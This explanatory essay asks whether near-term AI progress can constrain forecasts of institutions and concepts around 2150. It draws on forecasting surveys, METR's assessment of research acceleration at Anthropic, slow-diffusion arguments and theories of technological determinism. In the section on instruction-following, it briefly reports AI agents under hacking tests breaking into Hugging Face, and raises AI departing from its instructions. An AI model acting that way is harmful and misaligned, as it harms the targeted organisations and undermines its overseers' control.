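# What near-term AI progress can tell us about far-future institutions and concepts

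## What it means for AI progress to constrain a long-run forecast

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change society a great deal over the next few decades, but even those who agree about the near term often disagree about whether it can help us predict society in 2150 or 2300. Some think the way AI develops will limit which institutions and ideas can exist centuries from now. Others think such large and distant changes depend on too many things nobody has thought of yet for forecasts of them to be worth planning around.

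### The basic terms

An AI trajectory covers how fast AI improves over the coming decades, who controls it, how far it replaces human work and how reliably it follows instructions. Surveys usually specify only part of a trajectory. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI capability for 2030 and asked economists and other forecasters what would follow from each. At the slow level, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. At the moderate level, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. At the rapid level, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The levels don't specify who owns the AI, so rapid progress inside one government laboratory and rapid progress spread across forty firms would both count as the rapid level, though they are different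 trajectories and might well have different long-run outcomes.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though writers set the threshold differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) defines it only as AI that matches human intelligence across a range of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND report, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

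A long-run forecast is a probability judgement about conditions a century or more from now. It is institutional when it concerns rules and organisations, such as states, property, elections and firms. It is conceptual when it concerns the ideas people will use to describe and judge the world, such as person, work or death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that some respondents who expected very high growth wrote that in a radically changed world the United States may no longer exist. Others wrote that its gross domestic product (GDP) may no longer be a relevant indicator. "The United States will exist in 2150" is an institutional forecast, and "people in 2150 will judge an economy by its GDP" is a conceptual one. A forecast of American GDP in 2150 depends on both coming true. If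 the country survives but people no longer have a use for GDP, the forecast will not be about anything they care about, even if it isn't exactly false.

A constraint is a fact that makes some long-run outcomes much less probable without picking out one outcome. Lacking a coastline makes a country very unlikely to have an ocean-going navy, but leaves open nearly everything else about how the country runs itself. Someone can likewise claim that AI progress constrains the far future without describing the year 2300.

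### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about AI and the far future tend to slide between three claims:

1. The AI trajectory narrows the far future.
2. The AI trajectory makes the far future harder to foresee.
3. The AI trajectory makes little difference to the far future.

A typical argument for narrowing the forecast is that AI could stop institutions from changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions still hold to their original goals. If this worked, most alternatives to the constitution would become improbable for a very long time. This is an extreme case of lock-in, an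 event after which far fewer long-run outcomes still have a serious chance.

AGI can also be used to argue that the future becomes harder to foresee. Machines that invent faster than people do would add possibilities that no forecaster has considered, and some writers think foresight is impossible beyond the "singularity", a point of runaway technological progress.

People who think the trajectory makes little difference expect its effects to fade, which people in this debate call washing out. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes two ways this could happen to a change in institutions or values. Things could soon revert to how they were, or the same change would have happened anyway. People who hold this view need not think the far future is unpredictable. If courts of law have a 95% chance of surviving to 2150 under every AI trajectory, a forecaster can be confident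 about courts without considering AI at all.

### Measuring a constraint

Suppose two AI trajectories are equally probable, and an institution such as a national parliament survives to 2150 with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Before anyone knows which trajectory the world is on, the forecast is the average, 0.5.

A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is its variance, p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when the answer is certain. Once the forecaster learns the trajectory, p becomes either 0.8 or 0.2, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both cases. Learning the trajectory therefore removes 0.09 of the original 0.25, or 36% of the variance.

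If the survival probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45, the starting forecast is still 0.5, but learning the trajectory reduces the variance only to 0.2475, a drop of 1%. The share of variance removed is proportional to the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so shrinking the gap to a sixth of its former size shrinks the constraint to a thirty-sixth. Showing that AI has some influence on an institution therefore isn't enough, because a modest influence barely changes the forecast.

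Forethought's essay quantifies the narrowing claim by estimating that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That is close to the 36% in the parliament example, which gives a sense of how strong the claim is, but the essay's figure concerns how good the future will be and covers everything that happens this century. It is also a considered personal estimate, without a model that readers could use to recompute it.

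Variance is one of several possible measures of uncertainty. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from zero (certainty) to one bit (even odds). It defines the value of learning the answer to an earlier question as the expected drop in entropy about a later one. By that measure, the strong version of the example removes 28% of the uncertainty and the weak version 0.7%. These percentages differ from those for variance, but the lesson is the same, although Dai, Piao and colleagues note that different measures can rank the same questions differently.

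The arithmetic also shows how learning about AI progress can narrow a forecast on average yet worsen foresight in some cases. The starting variance of 0.25 is the sum of the 0.16 that remains within each trajectory and the 0.09 that comes from the difference between trajectories. Since the second part can't be negative, learning the trajectory can never raise the variance on average, provided the forecaster's probabilities are consistent. But it can raise the variance in a particular case. If the parliament has a 0.95 probability of surviving slow AI progress and a 0.5 probability of surviving fast progress, and the two are equally likely, the starting forecast is 0.725 and the variance is about 0.20. News of slow progress cuts the variance to about 0.05, while news of fast progress raises it to 0.25, leaving the forecaster less certain about the parliament's fate than before. Averaged over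 both cases, the variance still falls by about a quarter.

News of rapid AI progress would shift the surveyed economists' forecasts for 2050 somewhat and make them much less certain. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports the survey's median forecasts for the share of American adults in work or looking for it as 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 45.5% to 61.0%, wide enough to contain the medians of the other two scenarios. Growth forecasts show the same pattern. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives medians of 2%, 2.8% and 3.5% a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% interval under rapid progress from 1.0% to 7.0%. The survey does not show what the same economists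 would forecast for 2150.

### A constraint that exists and one that a forecaster can use

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster learns which trajectory the world is on. Nobody has learned this yet, and the available evidence about the next few decades of AI is patchy.

In the earlier example, the parliament survives with probability 0.8 on the first trajectory and 0.2 on the second. If the best evidence available today raises the probability of the first trajectory from 50% to 70%, the forecast rises only from 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The trajectory constrains the outcome as strongly as before, and someone who knew it would forecast 0.8 or 0.2. If evidence of that quality is equally likely to favour either trajectory, it removes on average a little under 6% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 36% for full knowledge of the trajectory.

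A second problem, which may be the larger one, is that the calculation assumes the forecaster knows how each trajectory would affect parliaments. Suppose the forecaster is only 75% confident that the first trajectory is the one that favours parliaments, and gives 25% to the reverse. Then the forecast is only 0.65 even if the forecaster is certain of the trajectory, and 0.56 with the 70% evidence. At 50% confidence, no amount of news about AI would change the forecast.

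Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. This is some evidence that uncertainty about AI's effects matters more than uncertainty about its rate of progress. But the study measured how much the experts disagreed, not how accurate they were, and growth and employment are easier to define than the survival of an institution. Still, if experts disagree about AI's effects on employment within 25 years, they probably can't reliably predict its effects on parliaments within 125.

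Tarsney draws a closely related distinction between two challenges. The control challenge is that people today could not substantially improve the far future even if they knew the objective chance of every consequence of every action. The epistemic challenge is that some actions may improve it, but people can't tell them apart from actions that would do harm or nothing. He finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible because of a thought experiment. Someone who knew all the chances could write a book of precise instructions for the relevant people, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. It is hard to believe that such a person could not influence the far future. Similarly, the parliament's survival probably depends on facts about the coming decades, but it is much less clear whether anyone can identify those facts in advance.

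Some researchers have tried to find near-term events that can constrain a long-run forecast. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would, in expectation, change their beliefs the most.

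Dai and colleagues tested how well language models do at a much easier version of the task. For each of 293 questions from a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as a probability, eight models proposed a smaller question that would resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers then compared the original question's market price over the day before the smaller question resolved with its price over the day after. The strongest models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Scores rose steeply with general capability, so later models may well do better. But the researchers could use market prices to check whether a smaller question had mattered, and no similar check exists for forecasts about 2150.

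### Why planners need some effects to be foreseeable

The issue is most pressing for longtermism, the view that what people ought to do today depends mainly on the possible effects of their actions on the far future. The argument for it starts from how many people may live in that future. Tarsney notes that humanity could survive for some 500 million years even if it never leaves the Earth, so nearly everyone who will ever live may live in the far future. But "ought" in this view is relative to evidence. If an action would save people in the year 5000 in a way nobody could foresee, that gives no one a reason to take it now. Longtermists therefore need some effects on the far future to be foreseeable, at least as a shift in probabilities. Their case then depends on whether the importance of the future grows faster with distance than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks.

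A planner needs constraints on things that matter and some way to act on them, so it isn't enough for an effect to be foreseeable. Tarsney gives the example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will very likely still be there in a million years and would not have been there if no one had buried it. The effect is predictable and lasting but unimportant. A fact about AI can also be excellent evidence about whether parliaments will survive without being anything a planner could change. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general. A decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance.

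How long a constraint must last to matter depends on who is planning. For Tarsney, the far future starts a thousand years from now, so a constraint that held for two centuries would hardly affect his argument, but it would matter a good deal to someone drafting a constitution or setting up an endowment.

### The main positions

Forethought holds that AI will probably make some lasting differences possible within the lifetime of people alive today, and that the expected value of some of them is predictable. Fisher and Severini sort the wider debate over AI and technological change into four camps. Strong transformationalists think AI will inevitably transform society radically. Weak transformationalists think this is likely but not guaranteed. Weak sceptics also try to predict technology over the long term, but reject the growth rates or models that transformationalists use. Strong sceptics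 think that no one can meaningfully make such long-term predictions, or that shorter-term ones should come first.

Other positions concern what a planner can do. Persistence sceptics, as Tarsney calls them, doubt that deliberate improvements to the world last long enough to justify the importance longtermists give them. Those who raise the problem of cluelessness argue that nobody has a justified view on whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to set out a range of scenarios and prepare for them without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but the campaign group itself works on AI's effects in the present and near future.

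## Which facts about AI progress matter for the far future, and how uncertain they are

Planners who hope to learn about 2150 from the next few decades of AI have five obvious things to watch. Four are the features that define a trajectory: speed, control, replacement of human work and reliability in following instructions. The fifth is whether AI systems come to count morally. Most published forecasts concern speed, though another feature may matter more.

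### What each feature bears on

The speed of AI progress affects whether institutions have time to adapt. A legislature that takes ten years to write and correct a law can cope with a technology that spreads over forty years, but probably not with one that remakes the economy in three. The arrival date itself matters less. Not knowing whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2050 adds little uncertainty to a forecast about 2300, because either date leaves at least 250 years for the consequences to play out.

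How concentrated control of AI becomes affects whether a small group could set the rules for everyone else, and the evidence is mixed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford what only the largest companies can do now. But where people compete directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks, the side with better AI has the advantage, and companies keep some of their best models to themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has not released the models that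 are speeding up its research. So AI in general may spread widely while a few groups control the strongest AI, and it is hard to know which would matter more for who governs in a century.

How far AI replaces human labour affects whether states and firms will still need people. The last few per cent of work matter more than the first ninety, because people who are needed for even a twentieth of the work can still refuse to do it. If AI can do every job, a government could in principle run a country without its people's cooperation. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks which still need humans would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. We can't tell from today's usage figures whether automation would stop at 95% or reach 100%.

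How reliably AI follows instructions affects whether the people who control it can get what they want from it, and for how long. Forethought's scenario of an AGI that enforces a constitution works only if the AGI stays obedient. An AI that departs from its instructions could take decisions about the future away from people altogether. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (AFP, August 2026, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*). Developers had not solved obedience by then, but the far future depends more on whether they ever solve it, and one year's failures are weak evidence about that.

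Whether AI systems come to count morally matters most directly for forecasts about future concepts, because it concerns who could be wronged, own property or vote. It is also the feature with the least evidence. Tests of AI measure what a system can do, and a system might pass all of them whether or not it has experiences. Whether people come to treat AI systems as persons may not depend on whether the systems have experiences, so a forecaster has to guess at both.

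### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters differ on which milestones they predict as well as when they expect them. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular updates on AI progress, uses milestones based on work inside AI companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an "automated coder" as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone reached roughly when a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over a team of the best human researchers with no AI.

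The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a broader target: AGI that beats a top-tenth expert across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This definition is reported in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone can score AGI predictions. Lee contrasts it with the State of AI Report, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review, which predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the latest estimate by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the AI Futures Project's reasoning but gives its main milestone a lower probability.

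| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on its demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
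| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the expert panel's median date for AGI as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it had arrived. Halving that gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying two medians is only approximate. The year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is therefore somewhat later than 2050.

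The AI Futures Project's dates have moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 until April. It shifted partly because new data came in on the length of task AI can complete, which seemed to be doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task an automated coder would have to manage from three years to one, because the latest model impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. Hassabis has moved too, having said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, though he also admits to using some urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. Still, being cautious doesn't in itself make a forecast more trustworthy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress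 wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters expected too little of the previous 18 months.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. In the capability stage, somebody demonstrates that AI can do a kind of work. In the deployment stage, organisations use it for that work. In the societal transformation stage, institutions and ways of life change as a result.

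A forecaster who predicts "AGI in 2030" and one who predicts "AI won't transform society before 2070" can both be right. That would happen if AGI arrives in 2030, deployment takes 15 years and society takes another 25 to reorganise itself. They disagree only if the second expects AGI later than 2030, or the first expects deployment and reorganisation to go faster. Asking each forecaster for the dates when they expect AGI to arrive, deployment to finish and society to have reorganised would show whether they disagree and about which stage.

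In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Full automation requires deployment as well as capability, so researchers apparently expected decades to pass between machines being able to do all the work and machines doing it. The gap narrowed between 2022 and 2023, when the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier and the median date for capability moved only 13 years earlier. Different wording can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so part of the gap may come from how the survey phrased its questions.

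Sorting forecasts by stage doesn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The stages also aren't independent, since someone who thinks AI will soon do its own research will probably also expect the two later stages to be shorter.

The third stage is the one that matters for a long-run institutional forecast. But all the dates in the table are for the first stage, and the most dramatic ones concern what AI can do inside the companies that build it.

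### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The November forecasts rely heavily on one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic scores its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express reports METR's central finding that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

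Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI on its own had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then brought their dates forward, using several extrapolations that mostly put a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The revision is reasonable, but a model that has just been so wrong isn't well tested, and they say they can't yet explain with confidence where it failed. Using the same evidence, Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noting that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

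Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". The pattern also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

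Figures from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, are much less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data they published about AI's success on their own staff's work. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

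These findings are compatible because people still run the research at Anthropic, and AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. An assistant that can reliably do 15-minute jobs might save a researcher a lot of time without being able to take over the project. Despite the redactions, there is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up at one company, but weaker evidence that AI is close to doing research alone. The forecasts for 2027 depend on both claims being true.

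### What might come after AGI

A forecaster who knew when AGI would arrive would still need to know whether AI then stops near human level. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI more capable than large organisations of people, and they set out four pathways to it. Developers could keep scaling up AGI with more computing power, or they could find a fundamentally better design. Many AGIs could form a collective that outperforms any of its members. AI could also improve the research that produces its successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. Several of these could happen at once.

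Genewein and colleagues base their case for continued growth on "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms need about a third of the computing for the same result. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. A decade at that rate would mean ten billion times today's effective compute.

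How much this would increase AI's ability is much less certain. If each equal step in ability needs ten times the computing of the last, tenfold yearly growth in computing produces only one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to computing, it also grows tenfold a year. Ability could grow faster than in either case if AI improves AI. Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x. If it instead grows at a rate proportional to x², the growth is hyperbolic, and x mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date.

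In practice, AI progress runs into obstacles first. Genewein and colleagues discuss diminishing returns, a shortage of good training data, limits on how long investment can keep growing, and the possibility that current methods reach their limits by the end of the decade. More advanced AI might also need far more computing to run, which would use up much of the saving from cheaper computing. Some of these obstacles may turn out to be mild. For instance, AI might generate its own training data. Researchers don't yet know how strong the others are. Uncertainty about a growth rate also compounds over time, and Genewein and colleagues warn that this may make a median forecast of little use for decisions.

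Their most important suggestion for the far future is that AGI might begin a series of upheavals. If so, a forecaster who learned exactly how AGI arrived and how society responded would know about only the first upheaval. That weakens the claim that the next few decades will narrow the range of possible far futures, unless the first upheaval settles something that later ones don't change.

### The case for slow diffusion

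Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gave people time to adjust. It distinguishes four steps. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, people and firms decide to use those products, and in diffusion, organisations, business models and laws change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't by itself produce faster social change. For example, factories could replace steam engines with electric motors fairly quickly, but they had to reorganise work before they got the full benefit.

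Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, adds that slow adoption also holds back innovation. He says AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people let it work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor argue that the thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and firms, regulators and users have many chances to shape the outcome at that stage.

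They also refuse to forecast very far. They describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's, in which people remain in control and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI. They say they don't know what comes after that. They suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would need, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers.

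Figures on use fit their view well. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* describes a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 37% of 1,719 respondents said AI contributed to operating profit. Lambert's *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". But use would also be low in the early years of fast diffusion. Distinguishing slow diffusion from fast requires knowing how quickly the figures rise, which single surveys don't show.

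The thesis looks weakest at AI companies. Anthropic's staff adopted each new internal model within months, and The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating. Any limit on the speed of invention isn't yet obvious. But Anthropic is one of the easiest places to deploy AI, because the people who build the tools also use them. Hospitals and courts have to consider patients, defendants, regulators and liability.

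Even at Anthropic, one comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion view. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, but the company's overall rate of progress only doubled. Perhaps the staff overestimated, since the figures come from informal polls and interviews. Or perhaps large gains on individual tasks run into limits elsewhere in the organisation, as the slow-diffusion view predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists essays they wrote in 2026 that make the same point, including one arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

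So the thesis is much better supported for deployment than for invention. It also makes less difference to a forecast for 2150 than it might seem. Lambert, who stresses how slowly society changes, thinks the AI revolution could take a century. Even then, it would finish by about the 2120s, so by 2150 society would have absorbed today's kind of AI on either the slow or the fast trajectory. The speed would still affect how much chance existing institutions had to steer the process, and therefore which of them survived.

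### Three questions that technical expertise doesn't settle

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about history and philosophy. The transformationalists inherited a picture of accelerating progress that is much older than modern AI. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The sceptics have less in common. They include philosophers who doubt that machines can think, modellers who expect growth to level off, and economists who distrust long-range estimates. Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate has to take a position, openly or not, on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict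 technology, and whether technological growth will stay exponential or slow down.

They published this in January 2025. The measured progress since then bears on the three questions very unequally.

AI progress in mathematics has weakened the case that only biological systems can do difficult intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues list AI contributions to research mathematics, including a proof about the equations that govern fluid flow. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If even some of these results hold up, that case is hard to maintain. But they don't answer the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini cite. He argued that AI which learns from human behaviour won't outperform humans where nobody has good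 data on the desired result. His worry was mainly about fields such as management, where it is harder to say what a good result is than in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

Philosophers such as John Searle make a different objection, that a machine could do all this without understanding anything. No proof, however impressive, is evidence for or against this. The objection matters for forecasting whether people in 2150 will regard AI systems as persons, but it is mostly irrelevant to forecasts about institutions, since a firm that wants to replace its accountants cares only whether the accounts are correct.

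How far ahead forecasts should look is no clearer than it was. Acemoglu deliberately looked only ten years ahead when he estimated AI's economic effects, and nothing since 2025 shows that he should have looked further. If anything, it is discouraging that well-informed people have moved their forecast dates by a year or more within a single year. But the revisions in this section all go in the same direction, which looks more like slow learning than random error.

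We have learned most from progress about the shape of growth, which Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have disputed for decades. Kurzweil, an inventor and leading transformationalist, accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but holds that new technologies keep replacing old ones, which keeps overall growth exponential. Modis, a sceptic, thinks overall progress follows an S-curve too. Early on, an S-curve and an exponential are nearly identical. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as on the exponential with the same k. At 10% it is 90% as fast, a difference that noisy data would easily hide.

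However, an S-curve's growth rate can only fall, and METR found that Anthropic's had roughly doubled. That counts against the idea that AI is already flattening out. It is also somewhat at odds with the finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which Fisher and Severini cite as support for the sceptics, though spending more on research can hide such a decline for a while. But the same data fit a single exponential that AI has made steeper, a second S-curve that began in 2025, or hyperbolic growth that will reach a limit in 2029. Modis's own forecast of internet adoption shows how little early data reveal about a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve and expected adoption to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. Two years of measurements can show that a plateau hasn't started yet, at least at one company, but they give almost no information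 about how high it will be, which matters far more for 2150.

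## How competition and costs narrow the range of future institutions

Forecasters who can't tell how capable AI will become can still ask how institutions would change if it made some kinds of work very cheap. People have asked the same question about earlier machines since at least the 1840s. Technological determinism is the view that technical change is the main cause of social change. Its more careful versions give one of the clearest reasons to think AI narrows the range of institutions that could exist in 2150.

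When a new technology changes what things cost, groups that adapt become richer or stronger than groups that don't. Institutions that depended on the old costs then lose the money, members or soldiers that kept them going. In fifteenth-century Europe, for instance, siege cannon made it much cheaper to knock down a castle wall. Kings who could raise enough tax to buy artillery defeated nobles who couldn't, and owning a castle no longer made a noble independent. Societies with cannon could still develop different institutions. France became a centralised monarchy, while the Dutch, who also had good artillery, became a republic.

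### From Marx's mill to military competition

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate on determinism.

The remark is poor history. *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie, 1984) cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills in favor of central water mills, where they could more easily collect dues. In that case the people in power chose the machine that suited them.

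MacKenzie points out that a thorough determinist has to claim both that machines cause social change and that nothing social causes the machines. Marx rejected the second claim in *Capital*, where he argued that social relations had shaped the machinery of the large factories. But a forecaster who thinks AI narrows the range of future institutions needs only a mild form of the first claim. As MacKenzie explains, "determine" can mean to set limits within which people still make choices.

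Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asked how much of Marx's remark was worth keeping. He thought the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order, because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. James Watt, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and steam power couldn't spread until industry could work metal accurately. Heilbroner also noted that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. He admitted that this was far from proof and that he knew of no empirical studies on the question.

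He then identified two ways in which production technology shapes society. It affects what kind of workers an economy needs and how they have to be supervised. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and largely choose their hours. A steam-powered factory needed less-skilled workers, all in one place for as long as the machinery ran, and managers to organise them. Heilbroner concluded that someone who knew what technology would exist in 50 years would know a good deal about the jobs and workplaces of that time but perhaps nothing about its politics. He wouldn't say whether the computer age would be capitalist or communist, but he was sure it would have technicians and bureaucrats. He was right, but this was a fairly safe prediction in 1967.

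Heilbroner thought machines influenced history most in market economies since about 1700, and in socialist economies that try to maximise output. Elsewhere, people may have little reason to adopt a better machine. Slavery, for example, seems to have discouraged the use of machinery. Even in market economies, adoption depended on local conditions. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to become established in France and England, then succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported the method.

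In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Competition for wealth and military strength pushes states and firms towards whatever combination of technology and organisation wins, and it can do so even if most of the people involved would prefer something else.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, above all at different scales. A historian who studies one invention or workshop finds people arguing about designs and choosing between them, while one who compares many societies over several centuries finds that those that chose badly often lost wars or fell behind.

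The mechanism also needs real competition. For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers kept foreign contact to a minimum and fought few wars. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, kept their privileges while European armies changed greatly. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and by 1876 it had a conscript army and had abolished the samurai's stipends. A power with no rivals could likewise keep wasteful institutions for as long as it lasted.

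### Hanson's forecast from one technology

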